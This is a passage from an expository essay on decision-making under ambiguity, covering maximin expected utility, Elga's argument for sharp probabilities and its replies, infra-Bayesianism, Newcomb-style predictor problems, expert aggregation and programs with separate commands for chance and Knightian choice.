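$$\min_i \big[\alpha f_i + (1-\alpha)\,c\big] \;=\; \alpha \min_i f_i + (1-\alpha)\,c.$$

Mixing with a constant therefore rescales and shifts every worst case by the same amounts, so the ranking does not change. Gilboa and Schmeidler also think the weaker axiom is easier to accept, because a mixture with a constant is easier to picture than a mixture with an arbitrary act.

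They then add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, which requires an agent who is indifferent between $f$ and $g$ to like any mixture of the two at least as much as either one. The remaining axioms are common to most theories of this kind. The agent ranks all acts in a consistent order, small enough changes in a mixture don't reverse a strict preference, an act at least as good as another in every case ranks at least as high, and the agent isn't indifferent among all acts.

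An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ and a closed convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that it ranks acts by

$$\min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P\big[u(f)\big].$$

The agent's preferences determine $C$ uniquely, and they determine $u$ up to the choice of zero point and unit.

For each act with a positive value, Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof constructs a distribution that gives this act exactly the value the agent assigns to it, and gives every other act at least its assigned value. They then build $C$ out of these distributions. One prior is therefore enough to value any one act correctly. The set is necessary because different acts need different priors. The prior that values the bet on A correctly overvalues the bet on B.

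The theorem gives a rational agent reason to use maximin only if the axioms are reasonable, and someone who sees nothing wrong with full independence has no reason to replace it with the weaker version. The theorem also doesn't settle whether the set should have more than one member, because an ordinary Bayesian satisfies all the axioms with a single prior.

It also doesn't tell the agent which distributions to include. The set $C$ comes from the agent's choices, which makes it hard to interpret, as Hill explains. Suppose two agents have the same utilities and one is more averse to uncertainty, in the sense that whenever it prefers an uncertain act to a sure payoff, the other does too. Then the more averse agent's set contains the other's. So an agent with a narrow set may have good information, or it may not mind uncertainty much, and we can't tell which from its choices. Hill points out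 that this is awkward for public decisions in which scientists are supposed to supply the facts and someone else the values.

The set in the theorem can be read as just a list of the distributions that a statistician considers possible. The rule is then Wald's minimax criterion, which he recommended for cases where a prior doesn't exist or the experimenter doesn't know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler present their axioms as support for that criterion. The support is conditional in the same way, because a statistician who accepts the axioms still has to justify the list.

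### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that a perfectly rational agent has a single precise probability for every claim. Let H be a claim, such as "it will rain tomorrow". A bet against H loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if H is false. A bet on H wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false. Somebody offers the agent the bet against H and immediately afterwards the bet on H. The agent knows all this in advance, learns nothing about H in between, and cares only about money.

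Accepting both bets pays 5 for certain, while refusing both pays nothing. (These are the offers from the earlier example of a missed gain, where tickets on either side were priced at 0.4 each, with every amount multiplied by 25.) Elga's main premise is that a rational agent will accept at least one of the two bets.

An agent with a single probability $p$ for H always accepts at least one of the two bets. It values the bet against H at $15 - 25p$, which is positive when $p$ is below 0.6, and the bet on H at $25p - 10$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.4. Every $p$ meets at least one of these conditions. But suppose an agent's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8, and it judges each bet separately by its worst-case expected value. That value is −5 for the bet against H and −7.5 for the bet on H, so the agent refuses both.

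Elga considered several rules that a defender of imprecise probabilities might use, and rejected each. Some let the agent act on any probability in its range. An agent following such a rule may refuse one bet as if $p$ were 0.8 and the other as if $p$ were 0.1. Levi accepted that his own rule allows this, and denied that an agent must use the same distribution for both choices.

A *midpoint rule* would avoid the problem by having the agent bet as if the probability were 0.45, the middle of its range. But then the most the agent will pay for a ticket worth 100 if H is true is exactly 45, and Elga asks why evidence too vague to determine a probability should determine an exact price. The midpoint rule also doesn't always give the agent a prior. If the agent knows only that exactly one of three hypotheses is true, each has a range from 0 to 1 and a midpoint of 0.5, so the midpoints add up to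 1.5 instead of 1.

Elga also considered an agent that, by refusing the bet against H, commits itself to accepting the bet on H. If refusing changes the agent's probabilities, the agent has changed its mind about the weather without new evidence. If refusing changes only the agent's plans, Elga asks why an agent that cares only about money should keep to a plan. Accepting or refusing the bet on H has the same consequences as if nobody had offered the bet against H.

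### The reply from foresight

Elga mistakenly counted maximin among the rules that let an agent refuse both bets. As in the earlier example, the agent knows that both offers are coming and can compare whole policies, so with this range maximin accepts both. Several philosophers pointed this out, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument does not work against maximin.

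The agent doesn't need to bind itself to the policy. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works backwards from the second offer. If the agent has accepted the bet against H, accepting the bet on H raises its worst case from −5 to 5, so it will accept. If it has refused the bet against H, accepting the bet on H lowers its worst case from 0 to −7.5, so it will refuse. Accepting the first bet therefore leads to a certain 5, and refusing it leads to a certain 0.

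Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a maximin agent accepts at least one bet, whatever its range. If its lowest probability of H is above 0.4, the bet on H is attractive on its own, so the agent will accept that bet if it has refused the bet against H. If its lowest probability is 0.4 or less, the agent accepts the bet against H, because accepting guarantees at least 5 and refusing can't guarantee more than 0. It doesn't always accept both. With a range from 0.1 to 0.2, it accepts only the bet against H, which alone is worth at least 10.

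Besides Elga's stipulation that the agent knows about the offers, the proof requires the agent to know its own probabilities, be certain that they will stay the same, be certain that it will follow the rule at the second offer, and remember what it did at the first. Chandler shows that even under these assumptions, some more permissive rules let an agent refuse both offers. These include Levi's rule and a rule that allows any act unless some single alternative beats it under every distribution in the set. Elga's argument therefore remains a problem for some ways of using a set of distributions, if one accepts his premise. Chandler points out that Elga defends the premise only by appealing to intuition, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that his assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong.

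Mahtani thinks the reply from foresight assumes too much about the agent. People with no precise probability for a claim tend to bet on it erratically. Someone unsure whether it will rain in London on a given day years from now might accept a bet at ten o'clock and refuse the same bet five minutes later, without having learned anything. Such a person can't predict how they will respond to the second offer. If they accept the bet against H and then refuse the bet on H, their worst case is −5, so refusing at the start looks safer. This seems a fair objection if maximin is meant to describe people. It is much weaker against an agent that calculates its choices from a stored set of distributions, because that agent can calculate its response to the second offer before answering the first.

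The reply has another drawback. A union agent's values for separate bets don't add up as a Bayesian's do, so whether it finds the bet on H attractive depends on what it did a moment earlier. Mahtani argues that this isn't the inconsistency Elga complained of, because the agent cares about its worst case, and its earlier action changes how the bet affects that worst case. But the agent then has to keep track of everything it has at stake that depends on H.

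An agent that doesn't foresee the second offer can still miss the sure gain. Elga's example assumes the agent foresees it, but in practice offers often arrive unannounced. Adding the hypothesis that another offer will come doesn't help, because the union still includes the possibility that none will come, and that possibility sets the minimum.

However, nobody can use such offers to make the agent lose money for certain if it accepts an offer only when doing so doesn't reduce the lower expectation of everything it holds. The agent starts with nothing, so that lower expectation starts at 0 and never falls below it, whereas bets that were certain to lose money together would have a negative lower expectation. This protection works for any number of offers in any order, as long as the agent's set of distributions stays the same throughout.

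## What justifies refusing to put weights on hypotheses?

A union agent can avoid sure loss, but that gives it no positive reason to do without weights. People who defend unions usually point to one of four situations, and Bayesians have a reply to each. The agent may be unable to describe the true environment, an opponent may respond to the agent's method, the world may depend on the agent's policy, or the agent's advisers may disagree.

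### When no hypothesis is true

Most theory about learning agents assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has positive weight. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees that the agent's predictions about what it will observe under its own policy eventually match the true probabilities. The theorem gives no guarantee when the true environment is missing from the hypotheses, which is called *non-realizability*. Appel and Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents infra-Bayesianism as a solution to this problem.

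Brittany Gelb gives an example of how badly learning can go in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. An agent watches a series of coin flips and assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, its probability that the next flip is heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the agent's assumption is false but does little harm. Its probability settles at 1/2, which is the best that any fixed bias can do.

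Now suppose the sequence has 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the first fifteen flips the agent has seen 5 heads and 10 tails, so it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 0.65. The next sixteen flips are all heads. The agent favours tails for the first five of them, and then favours heads for the first eleven flips of the following run of tails. More data doesn't help, because at the end of every long run the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that won't occur in the next run.

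We could fix this agent by adding the doubling pattern to its hypotheses, and we could do the same for any other pattern we think of. Daniel Filan, the host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, raised a version of this point in a 2021 interview with Kosoy. He asked why an agent with a convex set of distributions can't just average over the whole set.

Kosoy answered that a convex set can describe one property of the world and leave everything else open, whereas an average over the set is a single distribution that also makes definite predictions about everything else. An agent with limited computing power can only use distributions simple enough for it to compute, so whichever average it picks, it is certain that the world is that simple. Kosoy called this a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", and since the belief is false, she expects agents that hold it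 to run into trouble.

For example, suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits come from a fair coin, and the odd-numbered bits come from a second agent that the first can't model. Before each bit, someone offers the first agent a ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if the bit is 1.

An averaging agent that treats every bit as an independent fair flip values each ticket at 0.5 and always buys. If the odd bits are all 0, it loses 0.45 on every odd ticket. It never learns from these losses, because under its prior the past bits carry no information about the next one. A union agent whose set allows any behaviour on the odd bits values the odd tickets at 0 and declines them. It still buys the even tickets, since every distribution in its set gives them a value of 0.5.

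A Bayesian can fairly reply that this is a bad prior. If the averaging agent used Laplace's rule for the odd bits, it would start with a probability of 1/2, buy the first ticket, see a 0, and lower its probability to 1/3. If the bits stayed at 0, it would never buy another odd ticket, and its total loss would be 0.45.

But some other sequence defeats this agent too. Suppose the agent buys whenever a deterministic predictor gives probability $q > 0.45$ that the next odd bit is 1. On the sequence whose next odd bit is 0 whenever the agent buys and 1 whenever it declines, every ticket it buys loses and every ticket it declines would have won. If the predictor is Laplace's rule, the odd bits start 0, 1, 0, 1, and in the long run the agent buys about 55% of the odd tickets.

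We can build a losing sequence in the same way for any deterministic predictor, even one with a richer prior that might let it predict the alternating start. A Bayesian predictor's hypotheses also can't include its own losing sequence. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 0.55, so it gives the first $n$ odd bits together a probability of at most $0.55^n$. If the sequence had weight $w$ in the prior, this probability would be at least $w$ for every $n$. Since $0.55^n$ shrinks towards 0, $w$ must be 0.

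This proves that every deterministic predictor fails in some environment, but not that the agent is likely to encounter such an environment. Few processes run the agent's own predictor to decide what to do next. An agent that randomises its purchases also escapes this construction if the environment can't see its random draws. And if the odd bits are all 1, the union agent's caution makes it turn down a profit of 0.55 every time, unless it has some way to learn.

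One reader of Gelb's essay questioned whether agents need to simulate the world to learn about it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every two points are linked or the size of the largest group with no links. Both are hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner can ask about a network in which all $n$ points are linked, the first function returns $n$ and the second returns 1, so the learner can identify the function with one query.

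Kosoy replied that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. She thinks it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a feasibly learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the real universe. That seems right, but agents don't always need an exact description, as the alternating coin flips showed. The case for a union is strongest when an agent knows which part of its model it can't trust and errors in that part would have serious consequences.

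### The limited-reasoning objection

Nate Soares argued in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that none of this calls for a second kind of uncertainty. In his view, people are surprised by things they never considered because their reasoning is limited, and an ideal reasoner would have considered them. A limited reasoner can still expect to be surprised, so it can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", look for new hypotheses, and expect its probabilities to change a lot.

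Someone might, for example, put the chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease within 70 years at 0.5 and expect their estimate to be very different in 35 years. As long as they can't predict the direction of the change, they are reasoning as a Bayesian should.

In *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, Soares (2014) argues that the maximin rule, which he calls MMEU for "maximising minimum expected utility", divides an agent's uncertainty into two classes for no good reason. In one of his examples, two players have already finished a tennis match, and you know that one is far better than the other, but not which. You could say that the probability that Anabel, one of the players, won ought to be either 0 or 1, and put both values in your set of probabilities. Under maximin, you would then refuse a bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in your favour.

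As in the two-hypothesis bet, a maximin agent no longer refuses to bet if it can toss a coin to choose a side. But Soares has a good point about the set. Every coin that has already landed also came up either heads or tails, and hardly anyone would treat all past coin tosses as ambiguous. A union agent needs some principle for deciding which facts get no weights, and it can't just be that the agent doesn't know them.

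Soares also denies that maximin is a cautious rule. He imagines having to choose between two drawers, A and B, in a box that could be either of two boxes, one worse than the other. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. In the worse box, drawer A loses $1,000 with probability 0.99 and otherwise pays a prize large enough to give it a higher expected value than drawer B. A prize of $99,300, for instance, would give an expected value of $3. If the boxes are ambiguous but the gambles inside them are not, maximin selects the drawer with the higher expected value in the worse box, which is A, though most people would choose B.

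Soares would express caution through the utilities instead. He says he would refuse a gamble with slightly more expected money if one result in a thousand cost him 898 dollars, because such a loss hurts more than the extra money helps. If the amounts were already in units of utility, he would accept. This approach handles ruinous bets well, but it can't explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. All the bets there have the same two prizes, so changing the utility of money doesn't affect which bet has the higher expected utility.

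Other Bayesian models can produce some of the behaviour people associate with ambiguity. *A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty* (2015) represents uncertainty as a belief about an unknown quantity that governs all of an agent's future income. Suppose a worker has an even chance of earning 1 or 0 in each of ten years. If the years are independent, the chance of earning nothing in all ten is 1 in 1,024, and the worker can use savings to even out good and bad years. If one unknown fact determines all ten years, that chance is 1 in 2 and saving helps much less, so the worker has good reason to be more careful. A Bayesian would treat a bet on a single year the same way in both cases, but a union agent could treat it differently.

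Kosoy and Soares agree that the problem comes from limited reasoning. On AXRP, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism concerns uncertainty that agents have because they are bounded. The two disagree about what a bounded agent should do next, and reserving some probability for unforeseen possibilities doesn't settle that disagreement. An agent that gives "something I haven't thought of" a weight of 0.1 still needs to know how each act would turn out in that case. If it assumes that every act would do equally well, the extra hypothesis doesn't change any decision, as with the meteor. If it assumes that unforeseen events are as likely to help a given act as to harm it, it is treating the unknown as a fair coin, as the agent that kept buying tickets on the odd bits did.

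Assuming a fair coin is often sensible. If the agent's errors are unrelated to its choices, they should sometimes help and sometimes hurt, and an agent that always assumed the worst would give up a lot for no benefit. The assumption is dangerous when something in the environment makes the errors hurt the agent.

### Opponents who respond to the agent

Gelb describes an opponent of this kind, called Omega, which is good at predicting both the world and the people it plays against. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is independently "yes" with probability 1/2. Omega picks one question to ask. The player can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins 1.1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

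A Bayesian player, Bob, thinks a bet is worth $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$, so he bets. But whatever answers he would give, he has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions. Omega asks him one that he will get wrong whenever there is one, so his actual expected payoff is

$$\tfrac14 \times 1.1 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475.$$

Changing his beliefs about how Omega picks questions doesn't help Bob if those beliefs ignore his own policy. Under any such beliefs, either "yes" or "no" has a probability of at least 1/2 once he hears the question, so one of the bets always looks worth at least 0.05.

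Gelb's infra-Bayesian player, Ingrid, has a set that includes every way Omega might pick its questions. For any answers she plans to give, some member of the set makes her expected payoff negative. Refusing is worth 0 under every member, so she refuses.

Bob can do the same if he considers a hypothesis in which Omega's choice of question depends on his policy. Under this hypothesis, Bob's answers only have to affect which question Omega asks, not the facts it asks about. That doesn't seem odd, since many real opponents study the people they bet against, although Gelb thinks a player in Bob's position must accept an odd causal structure or lose money. If Bob gives this hypothesis weight $w$ and otherwise expects Omega to pick at random, betting is worth $0.05(1-w) - 0.475w$. This is negative once $w$ is above about 0.095, so a fairly small suspicion is enough to make him refuse.

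Both players could do better still with a private coin. If Omega can't predict the toss, answering at random is worth 0.05 whichever question comes up.

Soares agrees that agents need to be careful when there is a real adversary, and says that Bayesians also become defensive once they learn about one. He objects that a maximin agent stays defensive about whatever it has put in its set, even if nature turns out to be friendly. Commenters on his essay gave a simple example of Bayesian defensiveness, in which someone flips a coin and looks at it without showing you. You should assign heads a probability of 1/2, but you shouldn't offer to take either side of an even bet, because the other person will choose the side that wins. If they offer you a bet on one side, their offer is evidence about how the coin landed.

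How much evidence the offer of a bet provides depends on the other person's strategy. One commenter noted that someone who expects you to back out can safely offer a losing bet just to change your mind. A Bayesian needs a model of the person making the offer, who may have a better model of the Bayesian. A union helps most here, because the agent can guarantee itself a result without working out who is modelling whom. Kosoy considers it trivial that infra-Bayesian agents perform optimally in zero-sum games, because they already plan as if they had an opponent.

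### Predictors and the Nirvana device

The world can also contain a predictor that isn't trying to make the agent lose. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box or both the closed box and an open one. The open box contains 1. The closed box contains 10 if a very reliable predictor has predicted that the agent will take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Agents that take only the closed box leave with 10, and agents that take both leave with 1.

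Suppose an agent treats the two possible predictions as its hypotheses and forms their union.

| Choice | Prediction: closed box only | Prediction: both boxes | Worst case | Worst case with the Nirvana device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both boxes | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plain union favours taking both boxes, by 1 to 0. Averaging the same two hypotheses also favours taking both boxes, whatever the weights, because doing so pays 1 more under each prediction. The hypotheses cause the problem, because they treat the prediction as unconnected with the agent's choice.

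Appel and Kosoy solved this by changing the payoffs in the two cases where the prediction is wrong. The agent supposes that if it ever proves the predictor wrong, it gets the highest possible reward, which they call Nirvana. The worst case for either choice is then a correct prediction, which is worth 10 if the agent takes only the closed box and 1 if it takes both. If the predictor never makes a mistake, the agent never sees anything that contradicts this supposition.

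Kosoy introduced the device as an ad hoc trick. She later found a more natural version, in which a hypothesis assigns an empty set of distributions to an event it rules out. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so treating a wrong prediction as impossible produces the infinite reward.

The device works only if the agent takes the minimum over hypotheses. Suppose an agent averages instead, gives a weight of 0.9 to the prediction "closed box only", and values Nirvana at 100. Taking the closed box is then worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 100 = 19$, and taking both is worth $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 1 = 90.1$. The agent therefore takes both boxes, although almost all of that value comes from Nirvana, which never happens.

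But a Bayesian doesn't need the device. If a hypothesis can give a different distribution for each policy, then "the prediction matches my policy" is a single hypothesis, under which taking only the closed box yields 10 and taking both yields 1. Kosoy pointed out that agents that learn from rewards don't usually have hypotheses of this form. Their hypotheses describe which observation follows each action, so they can't directly express that something has predicted the agent. They can express that the predictor might do anything and that certain events won't happen. The union therefore lets the agent express a dependence it knows about, which is different from being unable to assign probabilities.

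The same method works for *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for 100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth $0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 499{,}950$, and refusing is worth 0. With the Nirvana device, the agent chooses to pay, because the coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads and exposing a wrong prediction. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers repeated versions of this problem and several related ones. Aryal and colleagues have tested an agent on a simulated version of Newcomb's problem.

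The device fails if the agent never gets a chance to prove the predictor wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the larger one only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. Consider an agent that takes only the larger box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. If the predictor wrongly expects this agent to take both boxes even when the larger one is full, it leaves that box empty, and the agent gets 1. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction and never reaches Nirvana. Its worst case is 1, the same as for an agent that always takes both boxes, although with a reliable predictor the first agent would get 10 and the second would get 1.

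Kosoy calls the missing condition *pseudocausality*. It requires that the outcome not depend on what the agent would do in situations with zero probability. One way to restore it is to add noise. For example, if the larger box is full with probability 0.01 whatever the prediction, a wrong prediction has a small chance of being exposed. But the agent must value Nirvana highly enough for that chance to matter. If Nirvana is worth only 11, the largest ordinary payoff, both policies have a worst case of 1.10. The better policy gets its full worst-case value of 10 only if Nirvana is worth at least 901. Kosoy also suggested having the agent add noise to its own actions, which learning agents often do anyway to explore. She described these fixes as somewhat hacky.

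The device also requires that the agent never see a wrong prediction. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the agent will occasionally receive an ordinary payoff in a supposedly impossible situation, so its hypothesis will be false. The agent would then need to model the source of the errors explicitly.

### Experts who disagree

The last argument for unions is about an agent averaging other people's opinions. Suppose two forecasters consider whether it will rain tomorrow and whether a biased coin will land heads today. The first gives each event a probability of 0.2 and the second gives each 0.8. Both consider the events independent, so the first gives "heads and rain" a probability of 0.04 and the second gives it 0.64.

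With equal weights, the averages are 0.5 for rain, 0.5 for heads and 0.34 for both. If the events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. The average therefore includes a correlation that neither forecaster believes in. In general, if the forecasters' probabilities are $a_1$ and $a_2$ for one event and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the other, and the first forecaster has weight $w$, the discrepancy is

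$$w(1-w)(a_1-a_2)(b_1-b_2).$$

It vanishes only if one forecaster gets all the weight or the two agree about at least one of the events.

Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, uses a similar example to argue against averaging. One forecaster gives rain 0.4 and heads 0.2, the other gives rain 0.6 and heads 0.8, and both treat the coin and the weather as independent. Averaging their probabilities for "heads and rain" gives 0.28, but multiplying their average probabilities for heads and for rain gives 0.25. Suppose they adopt the averages but still treat the coin and the weather as independent. Their average probability for "tails and rain" is 0.22, so they will sell for 22 a ticket that pays 100 if that happens. Independence gives it a probability of 0.25, so they will also buy the ticket back for 25, losing 3 whatever happens.

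The forecasters can avoid the loss by accepting the correlation. But Elkin points out that they should then be willing to pay to see the coin before they forecast the weather, which he considers absurd. He also cites people who don't think this is a serious problem. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner thought that violating agreed judgements of irrelevance hardly mattered, and Jon Williamson denied that such judgements should constrain rational belief.

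Paying to see the coin can make sense if the agent is unsure which forecaster to trust. In the example with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, heads is evidence for the second forecaster, whose weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent's probability of rain then rises to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The agent doesn't have to think that coins affect the weather, because the coin is evidence about who makes good forecasts.

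This reasoning fails if skill at judging coins is unrelated to skill at forecasting weather. A Bayesian can then use four hypotheses, one for each way of pairing a coin forecast with a weather forecast. With equal weights, the correlation disappears and the probability of heads and rain is 0.25. The Bayesian still has to decide how closely the two skills are related, and the probability of heads and rain depends on that decision.

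A union avoids that decision. It keeps the two forecasts as they are, and the events remain independent under each of them. Elkin recommends this, and he objects to requiring the set to be convex, because the convex hull would bring back the average with its unwanted correlation. (The hull gives every bet the same worst case, but it doesn't preserve independence in every member.)

He also warns against storing only a range for each event. Suppose another pair of forecasters gives the same separate probabilities as his original pair, but one thinks heads makes rain more likely and the other thinks it makes rain less likely. The range for both events together narrows from 0.08–0.48 to 0.12–0.32. The separate ranges for rain and heads don't change, so an agent that stores only those can't tell the two pairs of forecasters apart.

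The union has a serious weakness too, because it ignores how many experts hold each view. Suppose nine forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.8 and one puts it at 0.2. The equal-weight average is 0.74, but a union agent would pay at most 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Elkin himself thinks that a lone dissenter among ten equally competent experts may have to give way to the majority. If the agent leaves the dissenter out, it has made a judgement about reliability, which is the kind of judgement that weights express.

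## How can both kinds of mixture be used in one belief state?

An agent can choose between weights and a union separately for each thing it is uncertain about. Ellsberg's urn, for example, requires both an average over the draws from each composition and a union of the possible compositions.

Aryal and colleagues built a prototype agent in which the two kinds of mixture nest freely, so the result of one can be an input to the other. In one experiment, the agent holds a union of "safe" and "risky" worlds, with an ordinary prior inside each.

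We can draw a belief state with both kinds of mixture as a tree, with a complete hypothesis at the tip of each branch. Classical mixtures are forks with weights on their branches, and Knightian mixtures are forks without weights. To value an act, the agent starts with the act's expected value under the hypothesis at each tip and works back towards the root. It takes the weighted average at classical forks and the minimum at Knightian forks.

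Suppose a raffle organiser owes you a prize and will give you either 0.5 in cash or a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. You have no idea how the organiser will choose.

| Form of payment | Coin | Value of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with equal weights | Average | 0.5 |
| Union, organiser chooses before the toss | Average | 0.5 |
| Union, organiser may choose after seeing the toss | Average | 0.25 |
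| Union | Union | 0 |

In the third row, the worst case after heads is getting the cash, worth 0.5, instead of a ticket worth 1. The worst case after tails is getting a worthless ticket, so the average is 0.25. The last row is for someone who doesn't trust the coin either. The first two rows agree only because the cash equals the ticket's expected value. If the cash were 0.6, the first three values would be 0.55, 0.5 and 0.3.

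### Averaging first or taking the minimum first

Averaging a hypothesis with a union gives the same result as averaging it with each member of the union and then collecting the results:

$$w\Psi_1 + (1-w)(\Psi_2 \cup \Psi_3) \;=\; \big[w\Psi_1 + (1-w)\Psi_2\big] \cup \big[w\Psi_1 + (1-w)\Psi_3\big].$$

To build a member of the left side, we take one evaluator from $\Psi_1$ and one from the union. The second one comes from either $\Psi_2$ or $\Psi_3$, so the average belongs to one of the two sets on the right. Every member of the right side also arises in this way. If an act has the values $x$, $y$ and $z$ under the three hypotheses, then

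$$w x + (1-w)\min(y,z) \;=\; \min\big[w x + (1-w)y,\; w x + (1-w)z\big].$$

We can flatten any tree into a single union of weighted averages by using this distributive law repeatedly. This union can be much larger than the tree. If an agent averages ten partial hypotheses with two members each, the union contains up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ averages. But the agent can value an act without listing them. It calculates twenty expected values, keeps the smaller one from each pair, and averages those ten numbers.

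The reverse law fails. If a union contains an average, we can't generally move the union inside the average. With the raffle's values of 0.5, 1 and 0,

$$\min\big[0.5,\; \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 0\big] = 0.5, \qquad \tfrac12\min(0.5,\,1) + \tfrac12\min(0.5,\,0) = 0.25.$$

These are the second and third rows of the table. They differ in whether the worst case can depend on how the coin lands, as with the opponent who sees the coin.

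Moving the union inside the average gives it more members. The organiser could pay cash whatever happens, which is worth 0.5 to you, or give you the ticket whatever happens, which is also worth 0.5. But the union now also includes a ticket after heads and cash after tails, worth 0.75, and cash after heads and a ticket after tails, worth 0.25. The larger set can only lower the minimum, so in general

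$$\min\big[x,\; w y + (1-w)z\big] \;\ge\; w\min(x,y) + (1-w)\min(x,z).$$

The two sides are equal if $x$ is at least as large as both $y$ and $z$, or no larger than either. In those cases the same form of payment is worst for you however the coin lands, so seeing the coin first doesn't help anyone hurt you. If $x$ lies strictly between the other two and both weights are positive, the left side is larger.

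Which side to use depends on whether the unknown quantity can in fact vary with the random outcome. Somebody fills Ellsberg's urn before the draw, so its composition can't depend on which ball comes out. But if a supplier sets prices after reading the weather report, the unknown price can depend on the weather. If the agent doesn't know which situation it is in and has no weights for the two, it should use the larger set, which covers both.

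### Separate commands for chance and ignorance

Liell-Cock and Staton let a program include both kinds of uncertainty by giving each its own command. The command `bernoulli` draws from an urn with known contents, and `knight` draws from an urn with unknown contents. Each returns "true" or "false", which the rest of the program can use like any other value.

Two of their example programs return a colour. The first makes one Knightian draw and one fair coin toss. If the Knightian draw is "true", it returns red; otherwise it returns green after heads and blue after tails. The second makes two Knightian draws and uses one after heads and the other after tails. It allows a wider range of distributions, because it can return red after heads and blue after tails. If red is worth 0.5, green 1 and blue 0, the first program is worth 0.5 and the second 0.25, as in the raffle.

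Programmers expect that they can rearrange code in certain ways without changing what it does. They can swap two commands if neither uses the other's result. If both branches of an "if" start with the same command, they can move it in front of the "if". They can also delete a draw that nothing uses. Liell-Cock and Staton show that these rules together turn the first program into the second. The rules copy a single Knightian draw into both branches of the coin toss, and the two copies then look like draws from two separate urns.

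The rules can even turn a Knightian choice into a coin toss. Write $t \vee u$ for a Knightian choice between $t$ and $u$, and $t \oplus u$ for a fair coin toss between them. Suppose also that neither operation depends on the order of its two alternatives. Then

$$\begin{aligned} t \vee u &= (t \vee u) \oplus (t \vee u) \\ &= (t \vee u) \oplus (u \vee t) \\ &= (t \oplus u) \vee (u \oplus t) \\ &= (t \oplus u) \vee (t \oplus u) \\ &= t \oplus u. \end{aligned}$$

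The first and last steps hold because choosing between two identical things changes nothing. The second and fourth steps swap alternatives. The third step moves the Knightian choice in front of the toss, and a maximin agent should object to it. If $t$ is worth 1 and $u$ is worth 0, the second line is worth 0, because $u$ might come up after both heads and tails. The third line is worth 0.5, because each of its two alternatives is a fair toss. Someone who accepts all these rules therefore has no separate notion of ignorance.

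Liell-Cock and Staton solve the problem by giving each Knightian choice a name. Draws with the same name always have the same result, while draws with different names can differ. A programmer can then move a named draw into both branches without turning it into two draws. The first program uses one name and the second uses two, so the usual rules no longer make them equal. Swapping the alternatives now changes what "true" means for that name, so the second step of the derivation fails.

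They also prove that their method never gives a wider range of distributions than the standard method, which combines convex sets without names, and sometimes gives a narrower one. The standard method has to allow for a different Knightian result after each random outcome, even when the program makes only one draw.

Names matter even when there is no coin. Two tickets on opposite results of the same Knightian draw are together worth exactly 1, like the bets on A and B. If the tickets are on different draws, both could lose, so the pair is worth 0.

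The order of the stages also matters in infra-Bayesian theory. When Appel and Kosoy combine two uncertain stages, the worst case for the second stage can depend on the outcome of the first. A coin toss followed by an unknown choice is therefore a different belief from an unknown choice followed by a coin toss.

### Mostly trusting a prior

An agent may have an ordinary prior that it trusts, but not completely. It can give that prior a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and put the remaining $\varepsilon$ on total ignorance about which hypothesis is true. This *contaminated prior* is a classical mixture with a union inside it. If the prior has weights $p_i$, an act's value is

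$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_i p_i\, h_i(f) \;+\; \varepsilon \min_i h_i(f).$$

In the two-hypothesis bet with $p = 0.5$, the bet on A is worth $0.5(1-\varepsilon)$ and the safe act is still worth 0.4, so the bet is better only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2. By the distributive law, the agent's set contains every probability of A from $0.5(1-\varepsilon)$ to $0.5(1+\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the range is 0.4 to 0.6, which matches the earlier threshold for refusing both bets.

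An agent with a more confident prior can tolerate more contamination. If $p = 0.8$, the bet on A beats the safe act when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. If the agent also has a private fair coin, tossing it to choose between the bets is worth 0.5 for any $\varepsilon$, so the bet on A is the best option only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.375.

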